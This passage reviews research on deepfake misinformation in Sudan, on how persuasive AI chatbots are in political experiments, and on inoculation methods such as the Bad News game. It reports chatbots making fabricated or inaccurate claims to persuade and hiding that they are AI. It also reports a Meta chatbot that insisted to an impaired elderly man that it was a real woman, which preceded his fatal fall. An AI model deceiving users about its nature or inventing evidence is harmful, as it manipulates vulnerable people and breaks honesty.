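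Little of this distrust seems to have come from detecting AI. Only about 10% of the reasons people gave concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording as genuine but disputed what the presenter said about it, for instance by arguing that the army had good military reasons to use the buildings. Many of them would presumably have been easier to fool with a fake that suited their politics.

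The opposite problem arose in July 2023, when the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself as AI-generated. Investigators found that it was authentic, and in 91% of the 105 comments that Mohamed analysed, people distrusted his denial. The most common reason, at 35%, was that AI couldn't have made the recording. Commenters pointed to inside jokes, local jargon and overlapping voices. They were right that the recording was real, but they assumed, like Kirk's Scottish listeners, that a machine couldn't sound so local. As AI improves, that assumption will lead people to accept more fakes.

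These percentages describe popular comments on two posts, which are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion. People who comment on war news tend to have strong views, and X promotes material that its users already like. Mohamed also had to infer what commenters believed from short remarks, and the "distrust" category combined doubts about the story with doubts about the recording. The study is more useful for identifying kinds of reasoning than for estimating how common they are.

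Some people also doubted genuine videos. Early in the war, supporters of the army falsely claimed that the Rapid Support Forces' leader, known as Hemedti, was dead and that AI had generated later footage of him. Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47% either distrusted it or weren't sure. Some Sudanese would have seen his death as a just punishment or a hope of peace, and the existence of deepfakes gave them a reason to dismiss evidence that he had survived.

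Jokes can also turn into deception. In March 2024 a member of the public made a fake recording in which Hemedti and civilian politicians appeared to plot together before the war. People knew at first that it was AI-generated, but others later shared it as genuine, and Sudan's national television broadcast it. Viewers then had three reasons to trust it: a familiar voice, a familiar language and an official source.

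## Who is moved by persuasive chatbots

Experiments on chatbots measure how far a conversation changes someone's mind, whereas the experiments on voices and images asked people whether something was genuine. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary adults who chatted about political issues for about ten minutes. There is much less evidence on lonely people who talk to a chatbot every day.

### When persuasion is deception

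A chatbot can change someone's mind with true claims, with false ones, or by hiding what it is or its purpose. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. The researchers told it not to fabricate evidence or deceive, so if it complied, any persuasion was honest.

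In one part of a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told a model to use made-up information. Anyone who changed their mind because of an invented statistic was deceived, even if the policy it supported was a good one.

Concealing that a chatbot is an AI can deceive people even when its arguments are sound. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate online with either another participant or GPT-4, and told them which it was only afterwards. Participants recognised the AI about three times in four. The others left the debate with a false belief about their opponent. By contrast, the voters studied by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* knew that the AI would try to persuade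 them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Some cases are harder to classify. A chatbot can mislead with only true statements if it leaves out everything on the other side. It can also make false claims that nobody told it to make, because language models sometimes get facts wrong. The user is equally misinformed whether or not anyone intended it, so intent matters more for deciding who is to blame than for measuring who is susceptible.

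### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, then rated it again. The chatbot argued for a side the researchers had chosen in advance, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved opinion towards the chatbot's side by an average of 9.4 points.

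Chatting with GPT-4o persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message it wrote. The message moved them 6.1 points, and the chat moved them 2.9 points more. When the researchers followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained.

Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. The researchers also had a second model choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen drafts. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist or scammer therefore doesn't need the largest models.

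Relying on factual claims reduced the chatbots' accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the chatbots' claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and present high-quality evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That is around nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation.

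The experiment with made-up information does not support the idea that the falsehoods did the persuading. The model told to fabricate was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test of whether lies work, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result still suggests that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence and seldom notice how much of it is wrong.

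Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the chatbots supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where they supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Because the two chatbots in each country supported opposing candidates, the effect of each one alone is smaller, perhaps half the gap. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 9.4 points in Britain, where the control group had no persuasive conversation.

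In these elections too, the chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers told them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, about a third of the effect lasted a month.

Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a less familiar issue, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Presumably most Americans had made up their minds about Trump before the experiment, while few had thought much about psychedelics. How much people already know about a subject may matter more than what kind of people they are, although the Massachusetts sample was small.

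Salvi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could out-argue a person. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute debates, assigned each a side at random, and in half the conditions gave the opponent the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 161%. GPT-4 without the information did not clearly beat humans, and humans who had it did no better than those who didn't.

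The 81% figure corresponds to a difference of about a third of a point on a five-point scale of agreement, which is smaller than it sounds. In the other conditions, participants tended to shift towards the side they had argued for, so part of GPT-4's advantage was that it did not provoke this reaction.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether personal information makes chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of tailoring arguments to the user and found an average gain of only 0.4 points. Removing the personal details made no significant difference in Lin's Polish experiment, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's sample was about 85 times the size of Salvi's, so the smaller estimate is more reliable for political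 opinions. None of these studies tested the kind of personal information a scammer might use, such as a daughter's name and workplace.

All of these experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats even skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

### Which people move more

The main experiments contain less about differences between groups than their size suggests.

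| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Salvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No breakdown in the main paper | Older people moved less in Poland | About 43 people aged 65 or over |
| Education | No breakdown in the main paper | Not the leading trait in Canada or Poland | No separate estimate in the main paper |
| Party | No breakdown in the main paper | No significant difference in the shift in US vote choice | No separate estimate in the main paper |
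| Prior attitude | Larger shifts among people who disagreed | Larger shifts among a candidate's opponents | Unclear for strongly held opinions |
| Trust in AI | No breakdown in the main paper | More trust, larger shifts in Canada | Not among the traits recorded |

The results for age and trust in Lin and colleagues' study come from a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many traits at once for groups in which a treatment works better or worse. In Poland, age best separated participants who moved a lot from those who moved little, and older participants moved less. In Canada, the best separator was trust in AI. The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data and describe it as exploratory. The top trait also differed between the two countries, which is a reason to be cautious about both results.

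Still, the Polish result is the only direct evidence on age in these three studies, and it goes against the assumption that older people are easiest to persuade. Older voters may hold firmer political views, or may have been less engaged by typing to a chatbot. Neither would necessarily protect them from a chatbot that tried to influence what they did with their savings.

Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample of online survey-takers to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. If older or less educated people had been far more persuadable and underrepresented in the sample, reweighting should have raised the average effect. This is indirect evidence against very large differences between these groups, though it could easily have missed moderate ones.

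The small benefit of tailoring suggests that much the same arguments work on everyone, but the experiments on personal information can't show which groups are more susceptible. One group could change its views twice as much as another in response to the same arguments, even if tailoring those arguments added nothing.

Salvi and colleagues write that GPT-4 outperformed human opponents in every demographic group. But only about 43 participants were 65 or over, three or four in each of the twelve conditions, so the study provides very little evidence about older people.

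#### Party and prior opinion

In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot increased the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot increased the share for Trump by 1.4 points. Neither effect differed significantly between Harris and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots worked differently on the two groups, changing the preferences of the candidate's opponents and making supporters who might have stayed at home more likely to vote. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

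People who start out opposed to a chatbot's position generally move further toward it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average shift was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the shift among those who disagreed reached 26.1 points. Some of the difference arises because people who start lower on the scale have more room to move: a person who begins at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, while a person who begins at 20 can rise by 80. The larger shifts therefore don't show that opponents are more gullible, but they do show that initial disagreement is poor protection against a chatbot's persuasion.

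Very firm opinions may offer more protection. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at topics on which Americans tend to hold strong views, GPT-4's advantage was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate was still a 64% increase in the odds, and the interval ran from a 15% fall to more than a tripling. Only a third of the participants had debated these topics, too few to settle the matter. In the psychedelics experiment, which compared people at both extremes with a control group, 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation and 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Even people with strong views could shift a good deal on a subject they had perhaps not examined closely.

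### Trust in AI

Trust in AI is the personal trait most consistently linked to persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) write in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that people who distrust AI change their minds less after talking to it. The paper cites Lin and colleagues and an earlier study of chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories.

This correlation might have other causes, since people who distrust AI may also be older, more interested in politics or more stubborn. Experiments that change how randomly chosen participants see the chatbot give better evidence. In the economics experiment, leading participants to think that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less persuasive, and a brief warning about AI persuasion has a similar effect. People's view of the chatbot therefore does seem to affect how much it persuades them.

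This seems to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' finding that participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its side than those who thought it was human. However, participants formed this belief after the debate, so they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were so good. Losing to a machine may also be less embarrassing than losing to a person. Either way, people can know that a speaker is a machine without distrusting it, so an "AI" label may do little to protect someone who thinks well of AI.

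Distrust can also stop people from correcting a misconception. In the economics experiment, the "biased" chatbot had been instructed to be honest and to argue for the view of most economists, and many of the people who resisted it kept a misconception as a result. Blanket distrust, like a response bias towards "fake", leads people to reject true claims as well as false ones. Better protection would make people resist false claims more than true ones, but none of the three main experiments reports whether any group was less persuaded when a chatbot's claims were false.

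### Treating a chatbot as a person

Anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it had a human mind and intentions, could make a chatbot more persuasive by making it seem sincere. People often assume that older people are most prone to it. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* tested 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, health disorders and medication, and received scripted answers from what looked like a language model. Half heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The system called itself "I" for half of the participants and "the system" for the others.

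Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) rated the system about 1.1 points less human-like than average on a scale with a maximum of 25, while Millennials (27 to 42) and Baby Boomers (58 to 77) rated it about half a point more human-like. Generation Z also considered it less trustworthy. The voice made the system seem slightly more human and its answers more accurate, by about the same amount at every age. Its use of "I" made no difference to how human it seemed.

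Millennials and Generation X, the people between 27 and 57, had the most faith in the system's individual answers. The oldest participants rated the system's overall trustworthiness no higher than average and, like Generation Z, rated its answers as less accurate than average. Older people did score higher on a measure of "emotional trust", which included whether the system was honest and had the user's interests at heart, but responses to the four questions in that measure were not very consistent with one another. Baby Boomers seem to have been more inclined than younger people to see the system as a person, but no more inclined to believe what it told them.

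Earlier research on age and trust in machines is just as mixed. In the studies the paper reviews, younger people trusted voice assistants more than middle-aged people did, and older people put more trust in automated technology and in a virtual clinician. The kind of machine and the task probably matter. The new study also excluded people who had never used voice technology, and they may see a talking machine quite differently.

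These results seem to conflict with the persuasion experiments. If trust in AI makes people easier to persuade, and Generation Z trusts it least, then young adults should change their views least, but in Poland older people did. Both findings could be right, because the countries and systems differed and the generational study didn't test persuasion. Even so, people's answers to questions about trust shouldn't be used to rank age groups by how easily they are persuaded.

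### Long relationships with chatbots

The main experiments lasted minutes, whereas a person may talk to a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or romantic partner, every day for months. The participants were paid, aged 18 or over, and able to follow a written argument. Hackenburg and colleagues screened out people who failed a short writing test. People with dementia are unlikely to have taken part.

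Repeated conversations could make chatbots much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention the main limit on political chatbots, because few people outside a paid study would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a machine. People who use companion chatbots already choose to spend time talking to them. The effect of a single conversation shrinks by more than half within a month, but a chatbot that returns to the subject each evening could renew it. It could also learn what its user fears or wants, whereas Salvi and colleagues gave their chatbot only a few demographic facts. But repetition might equally bore people or make them wary, and short experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

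Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. The low trust among Generation Z is weak evidence that these teenagers would resist persuasion, because that study's youngest participants were 18 and its Generation Z participants were judging factual answers from an unfamiliar system. A 14-year-old may doubt a chatbot's facts about medication and still take its advice about a friend. High use also shows that teenagers are exposed to chatbots, not that they are easily persuaded, and most of their conversations may involve no attempt to persuade them.

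If heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people, it is hard to tell whether they turned to chatbots because they were lonely or became lonelier because they neglected their friends after they started using them. In the first case, the chatbots attract people whose isolation may already make them easier to deceive, while in the second, the chatbots may be making their users more vulnerable.

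Cognitive impairment can keep people from realizing that they are talking to a machine. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He exchanged flirtatious messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He set out to visit, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died of his injuries. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

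Wongbandue was deceived about whether he was talking to a person. The deception followed the same steps as a scam, from exposure to belief to compliance, but no criminal was involved and nobody was after his money, so a tally of financial losses would not include it. He wasn't isolated either, since his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. His case fits the pattern Sergeyev and colleagues suggested, because he could still use a phone and leave the house but could no longer reliably tell a chatbot from a woman who wanted to meet him.

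## What inoculation is and how its success is measured

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s as a defence against persuasion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Stopping the Spread of Misinformation* quotes his phrase for the idea, a "vaccine for a brainwash". McGuire thought a weakened argument could prepare the mind much as the weakened virus in some vaccines prepares the immune system for the real one.

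McGuire tested this on college students, using "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone holds and hardly anyone attacks, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Because people rarely hear objections to these beliefs, they have little practice answering them. He warned students that the belief might be attacked, then gave them a weak argument against it together with a refutation. Later he presented a stronger attack and measured how strongly they still held the belief.

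Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes two mechanisms behind the effect. "Threat" is the recognition that one's position is vulnerable, which gives a person a reason to defend it. "Refutational pre-emption" means working out answers to opposing arguments in advance. Giving people more reasons for what they already believed, which McGuire called a supportive defence, protected them less. A 2010 meta-analysis that Komissarov cites also found some protection against arguments the inoculation had not mentioned.

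Success was easy to define in McGuire's experiments because students either kept the belief being protected or gave it up. With fake news, deepfakes and scam calls, people have to reject what is false and still accept what is genuine. Much of the dispute about modern inoculation stems from this difference.

### Kinds of inoculation

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which prepares people for a particular false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which prepares them for a method of misleading that can appear in many claims. An issue-based inoculation against the fake recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan would have required someone to predict the recording's content. A technique-based one could have taught people in advance how fake leaks work. The drawback of the technique-based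 approach is that honest messages often use the same techniques, as when a real call from a hospital is urgent and upsetting.

Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people read or watch someone else's refutation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested the best-known examples, five short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. In active inoculation, people come up with the counterarguments themselves or produce misleading content in a game. The first study of one such game, Bad News, had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that active participation protects people better than passive exposure, although Komissarov cites it as showing this.

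### A session of Bad News

Bad News is a free browser game that people have played more than a million times. In a typical experiment, participants rate the reliability of true and false headlines or social media posts from 1 to 7, then play for about 15 minutes.

The player takes the role of a fake-news producer who wants as many followers as possible without losing credibility. The player sees Twitter-style posts and chooses what to do next, for example which of several false stories to share. Two meters track followers and credibility. The game rewards choices that use a manipulation technique and nudges players towards the technique if they avoid it.

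The game introduces six techniques one at a time: impersonating someone, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling (provoking outrage). Players earn a badge for each technique and win by collecting all six, with their number of followers as the final score. They lose if their credibility falls to zero. After the game, participants rate headlines again.

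The game's false stories serve as McGuire's weakened dose. The refutation is less explicit than in his experiments, because players mainly learn how a trick works by using it. Fake kidnapping calls also rely on impersonation and emotional pressure, but the game presents these tactics in social media posts rather than phone calls.

A similar game, Go Viral!, takes about five minutes and covers three techniques, all in the context of Covid-19.

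### Warnings, tips, prompts and corrections

Several other methods resemble inoculation, and researchers don't always keep them apart. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Method | What people receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | Notice that deception is likely | "Scammers are using cloned voices" |
| Inoculation | A warning, a weakened example and its refutation | A clumsy fake plea from a "grandson", followed by an explanation of why he demands secrecy |
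| Literacy tips | General rules for checking content | "Look for a second source" |
| Accuracy prompt | A reminder to think about truth | "How accurate is this headline?" |
| Debunking | A correction after people have met the falsehood | "The recording you heard yesterday was fake" |

A general warning about misleading posts can lower people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Clayton and colleagues found this effect in a 2020 experiment, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

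Literacy training is the approach most similar to inoculation. *Countering Misinformation* puts the two in one category because both try to improve people's skills. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford says he has heard inoculation theory described as a way to rebrand media literacy without citing research on education.

Accuracy prompts teach nothing new and are based on the assumption that people can already judge a claim if they stop to think. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. They found that prompts improved the quality of the news people were willing to share, which is a different outcome from how accurate their beliefs were.

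Debunkers have the advantage of knowing exactly which claim to address, but some people still believe a falsehood after a correction. Studies comparing debunking with prebunking have reached opposite conclusions about which works better.

### What the games changed

Early studies judged Bad News by whether players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) compared players with people who had played Tetris and reported results for 18 fake headlines. The Bad News players became better at spotting the manipulation and more confident in their judgement. Participants also rated true headlines, but the paper left those ratings out.

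Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the raw data from this and four other papers on Bad News and Go Viral!. They measured discrimination with the AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and calculated it by treating each point on the seven-point scale in turn as the boundary between "true" and "false". For response bias they used a measure called B″D instead of c, because it doesn't assume that people's impressions follow a normal distribution. If *t* is the share of true items that a person calls true, and *f* is the share of false items that they call true, then

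B″D = [(1 − t)(1 − f) − tf] / [(1 − t)(1 − f) + tf]

The result runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to 1, for someone who calls everything false. For example, a player might believe 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones before the game, and 70% and 20% afterwards. Their result rises from −0.26 to 0.26, although d′ stays at 1.37.

The reanalysis repeatedly found this pattern of more suspicion without better discrimination. In the table below, a positive effect on bias means a shift towards "false", and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

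| Group | People | AUC before | AUC after | Effect on discrimination (d) | Effect on bias (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first study (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Bad News, Basol and colleagues | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Tetris, Basol and colleagues | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Go Viral!, first study (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.06* | 0.27* |
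| Go Viral!, second study (2021) | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.59* | 0.84* |
| Control group, second study (2021) | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46* | 0.19 |

The effect sizes in the last two rows come from a different calculation and aren't comparable with the others. The AUC values are comparable, and they show that people who played Go Viral! improved only slightly more than the control group. Most of the players' improvement therefore probably didn't come from the game.

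The gain in the 2019 study is also doubtful, because its true and false items were poorly matched. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, the Cambridge psychologists who ran it, invented the three false items but took the two true ones from major news events. Players rated the true items near the top of the scale before the game. Players who became more suspicious in general could still trust the news they remembered and lower their ratings only for the unfamiliar items, which would raise the AUC even if they had learned no new skill.

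In a smaller experiment, Maertens and colleagues (2020) report that trust in true news clearly fell among 58 Bad News players, from an average rating of 5.71 to 5.30. They attribute the drop to having too few true items for a reliable measure. That is a fair defence of the game, but it is also a reason to doubt favourable results from equally short tests.

General suspicion is harmful because people already tend to be suspicious of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people were better at rating false news as false than true news as true. As with phone calls, most people also encounter far more genuine items than fakes, which adds to the harm from false alarms.

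### Later tests

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists 14 experiments on Bad News that researchers have analysed in this way. Six found a significant improvement in discrimination on at least one set of items. Ten of the 12 with figures for response bias found a significant shift towards judging items false. One of these, a study of 353 Canadian undergraduates by Graham and colleagues, found more suspicion but no better discrimination.

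The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, came from an Indian study of 1,002 participants by Iyengar and colleagues. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian adults and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after.

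That result makes a gain as large as 0.45 unlikely for people like these, though a gain of about 0.1 could easily have gone unnoticed. The order of the headlines alone can't explain the earlier finding, because the 74 participants who saw them in the original order didn't improve either. It might matter that the headlines were several years older by then, or that the participants came from an online platform instead of Indian universities.

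Seabrooke and colleagues also seem too dismissive of a Swedish classroom study by Axelsson and colleagues when they call its effect negligible, at 0.06. AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 among 516 teenagers, and an effect of 0.06 couldn't have produced the reported p-value, below 0.001, in a sample of that size. If the teenagers' scores varied about as much as those of the 2019 players, the effect is around 0.2. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice.

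### The defenders' reply

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden, used the critics' method in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news. They found no increase in response bias, which suggests that inoculation doesn't make people more distrustful of news in general.

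Stafford considers the analysis rigorous and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, adding more experiments like them wouldn't remove it. The same caution applies to the critics, since the 2023 reanalysis and the new Indian experiment share two researchers.

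Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation makes people more sceptical without helping them tell true from false information. But the study tested fact-checks and media literacy tips, so it is better evidence about those methods.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint by other researchers, combined individual data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to answer "false" but no better at telling true from false. Accuracy prompts had no significant effect on either measure. Paying people for correct answers made them better at telling true from false without making them readier to answer "false", so some mistakes apparently come more from lack of effort than from lack of skill.

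*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation about accuracy made people better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgements of true statements and of false statements in favour of climate action hardly changed. A well-targeted inoculation should be this selective, but the effect was small and the analysis was exploratory.

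### Why the results differ

The choice of test items can decide the outcome. Many experiments used only two true headlines, so a result may depend on whether participants had already read one of them. Fake headlines written to display a technique are also easier to spot after a lesson on that technique than fakes taken from real life. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) used real viral misinformation and concluded that Bad News protected players against it. But in their first experiment, with 1,216 players, the effect in the signal detection analysis was 0.02 on discrimination and 0.37 on bias.

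Researchers also asked different questions. In the Bad News studies they asked how reliable an item was, and in the Go Viral! studies they asked how manipulative it was. A true post can be manipulative, and a false one can use neutral language, so people who improve on one question may not improve on the other.

The interventions also differed, as the 2023 reanalysis covered only two games, whereas the defenders included videos. Additions to a game may matter too. Leder and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,558 people. Those who only played Bad News shifted towards answering "false" by 0.35 standard deviations and didn't improve in discrimination. Those who also did exercises with feedback on their answers shifted by only 0.16, and their discrimination improved by 0.06. Bad News by itself teaches players a lot about false news but very little about recognising true news, and feedback may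 correct some of that imbalance.

Part of the disagreement is about how large an effect has to be to matter. With thousands of participants, a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations will be statistically significant, so one side can call it consistent and the other negligible. The conflict over response bias is harder to explain this way, because the critics found shifts of 0.3 or more in some of the same group's experiments. I would put the benefit of the games between zero and about 0.2 standard deviations, with a real risk of added suspicion. The case for the videos may be stronger, but it depends more on experiments by their developers.

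### Recognising a trick and judging the truth

Someone can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at judging whether a claim is true. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. The studies had 7,286 participants, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged headlines, and some participants first received an inoculation against emotionally manipulative language.

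The inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but by itself it didn't help them tell true content from false. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people got better at this when they received an accuracy prompt before the inoculation video. The prompt alone didn't work either, as the paper's title indicates.

In *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains that people deciding whether to share something often think about whether it is important or makes them look good, and less about whether it is true. A video about emotional language may direct their attention to tone, and the prompt brings it back to truth. The result is hard to dismiss as an attack by outsiders because Stephan Lewandowsky, a leading advocate of inoculation, worked on both these studies and the defenders' meta-analysis.

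Recognising a technique may also not help much because true headlines can use it too. Suppose 60% of false headlines and 50% of true ones use emotional language. A reader who thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and then notices emotional language, should raise the chance that it is false only from 50% to about 55%. A reader who rejects every emotional headline will reject half of the true ones. Teaching a technique helps readers tell true headlines from false ones only to the extent that liars use it more than honest people do. Reputable newspapers also use some of the techniques in Bad News, such as polarising language.

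### The playbook experiment

Most of this research used false claims written by people. Guo, Ye and colleagues used AI-generated claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026). They first identified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted them into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of claims.

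They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions: no briefing, an accuracy prompt, a briefing on the strategies, a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false, or both the briefing and the reminder. People who received the strategy briefing read about the 13 groups and practised on three claims with feedback. Every participant then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7.

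Seven of the 20 claims were true and came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o wrote the other 13, which were false.

On average, the full briefing didn't significantly improve judgement. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points (0.15 standard deviations) wider with the full briefing than with none. With about 150 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only effects at least about twice that size. In a secondary analysis, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, a barely significant increase.

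The briefing seemed to help more with unfamiliar claims. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics that participants said they didn't know, but by only 0.04 points for claims on familiar topics. This makes sense, because readers who know the facts need fewer clues from the wording. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so it could have influenced those ratings.

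Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five conditions, so the briefing doesn't seem to have made people more cynical. This is the experiment's most encouraging result, and it may be partly due to the reminder that a persuasive message isn't necessarily false. The accuracy prompt didn't significantly improve judgement.

A language model wrote all of the false claims in the experiment and none of the true ones, so participants may have noticed differences in style instead of judging whether the claims were true. A better test would also include true claims written by AI. People were also less likely to finish the experiment if they had to read the strategy briefing (85% compared with 92%), and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

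Guo and colleagues gave the same briefing to GPT-4o-mini, which they had told to answer as American adults. The gap in its ratings widened by 1.29 points, more than five times the average improvement among real people. Simulated participants cost less than real ones, but researchers relying on them here would have greatly overestimated how well the briefing works.

### What a convincing test needs

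A convincing test needs many genuine items as well as many fakes. It should also swap the items used before and after the training, and give a control group similar material without the lesson. Many studies don't meet these standards. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies and concluded that inoculation improves discernment, but only 12 of them had measured discernment. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) have criticised its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. A newer meta-analysis of 40 studies and 85,373 people, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, measured only how people responded to misleading content, so it can't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

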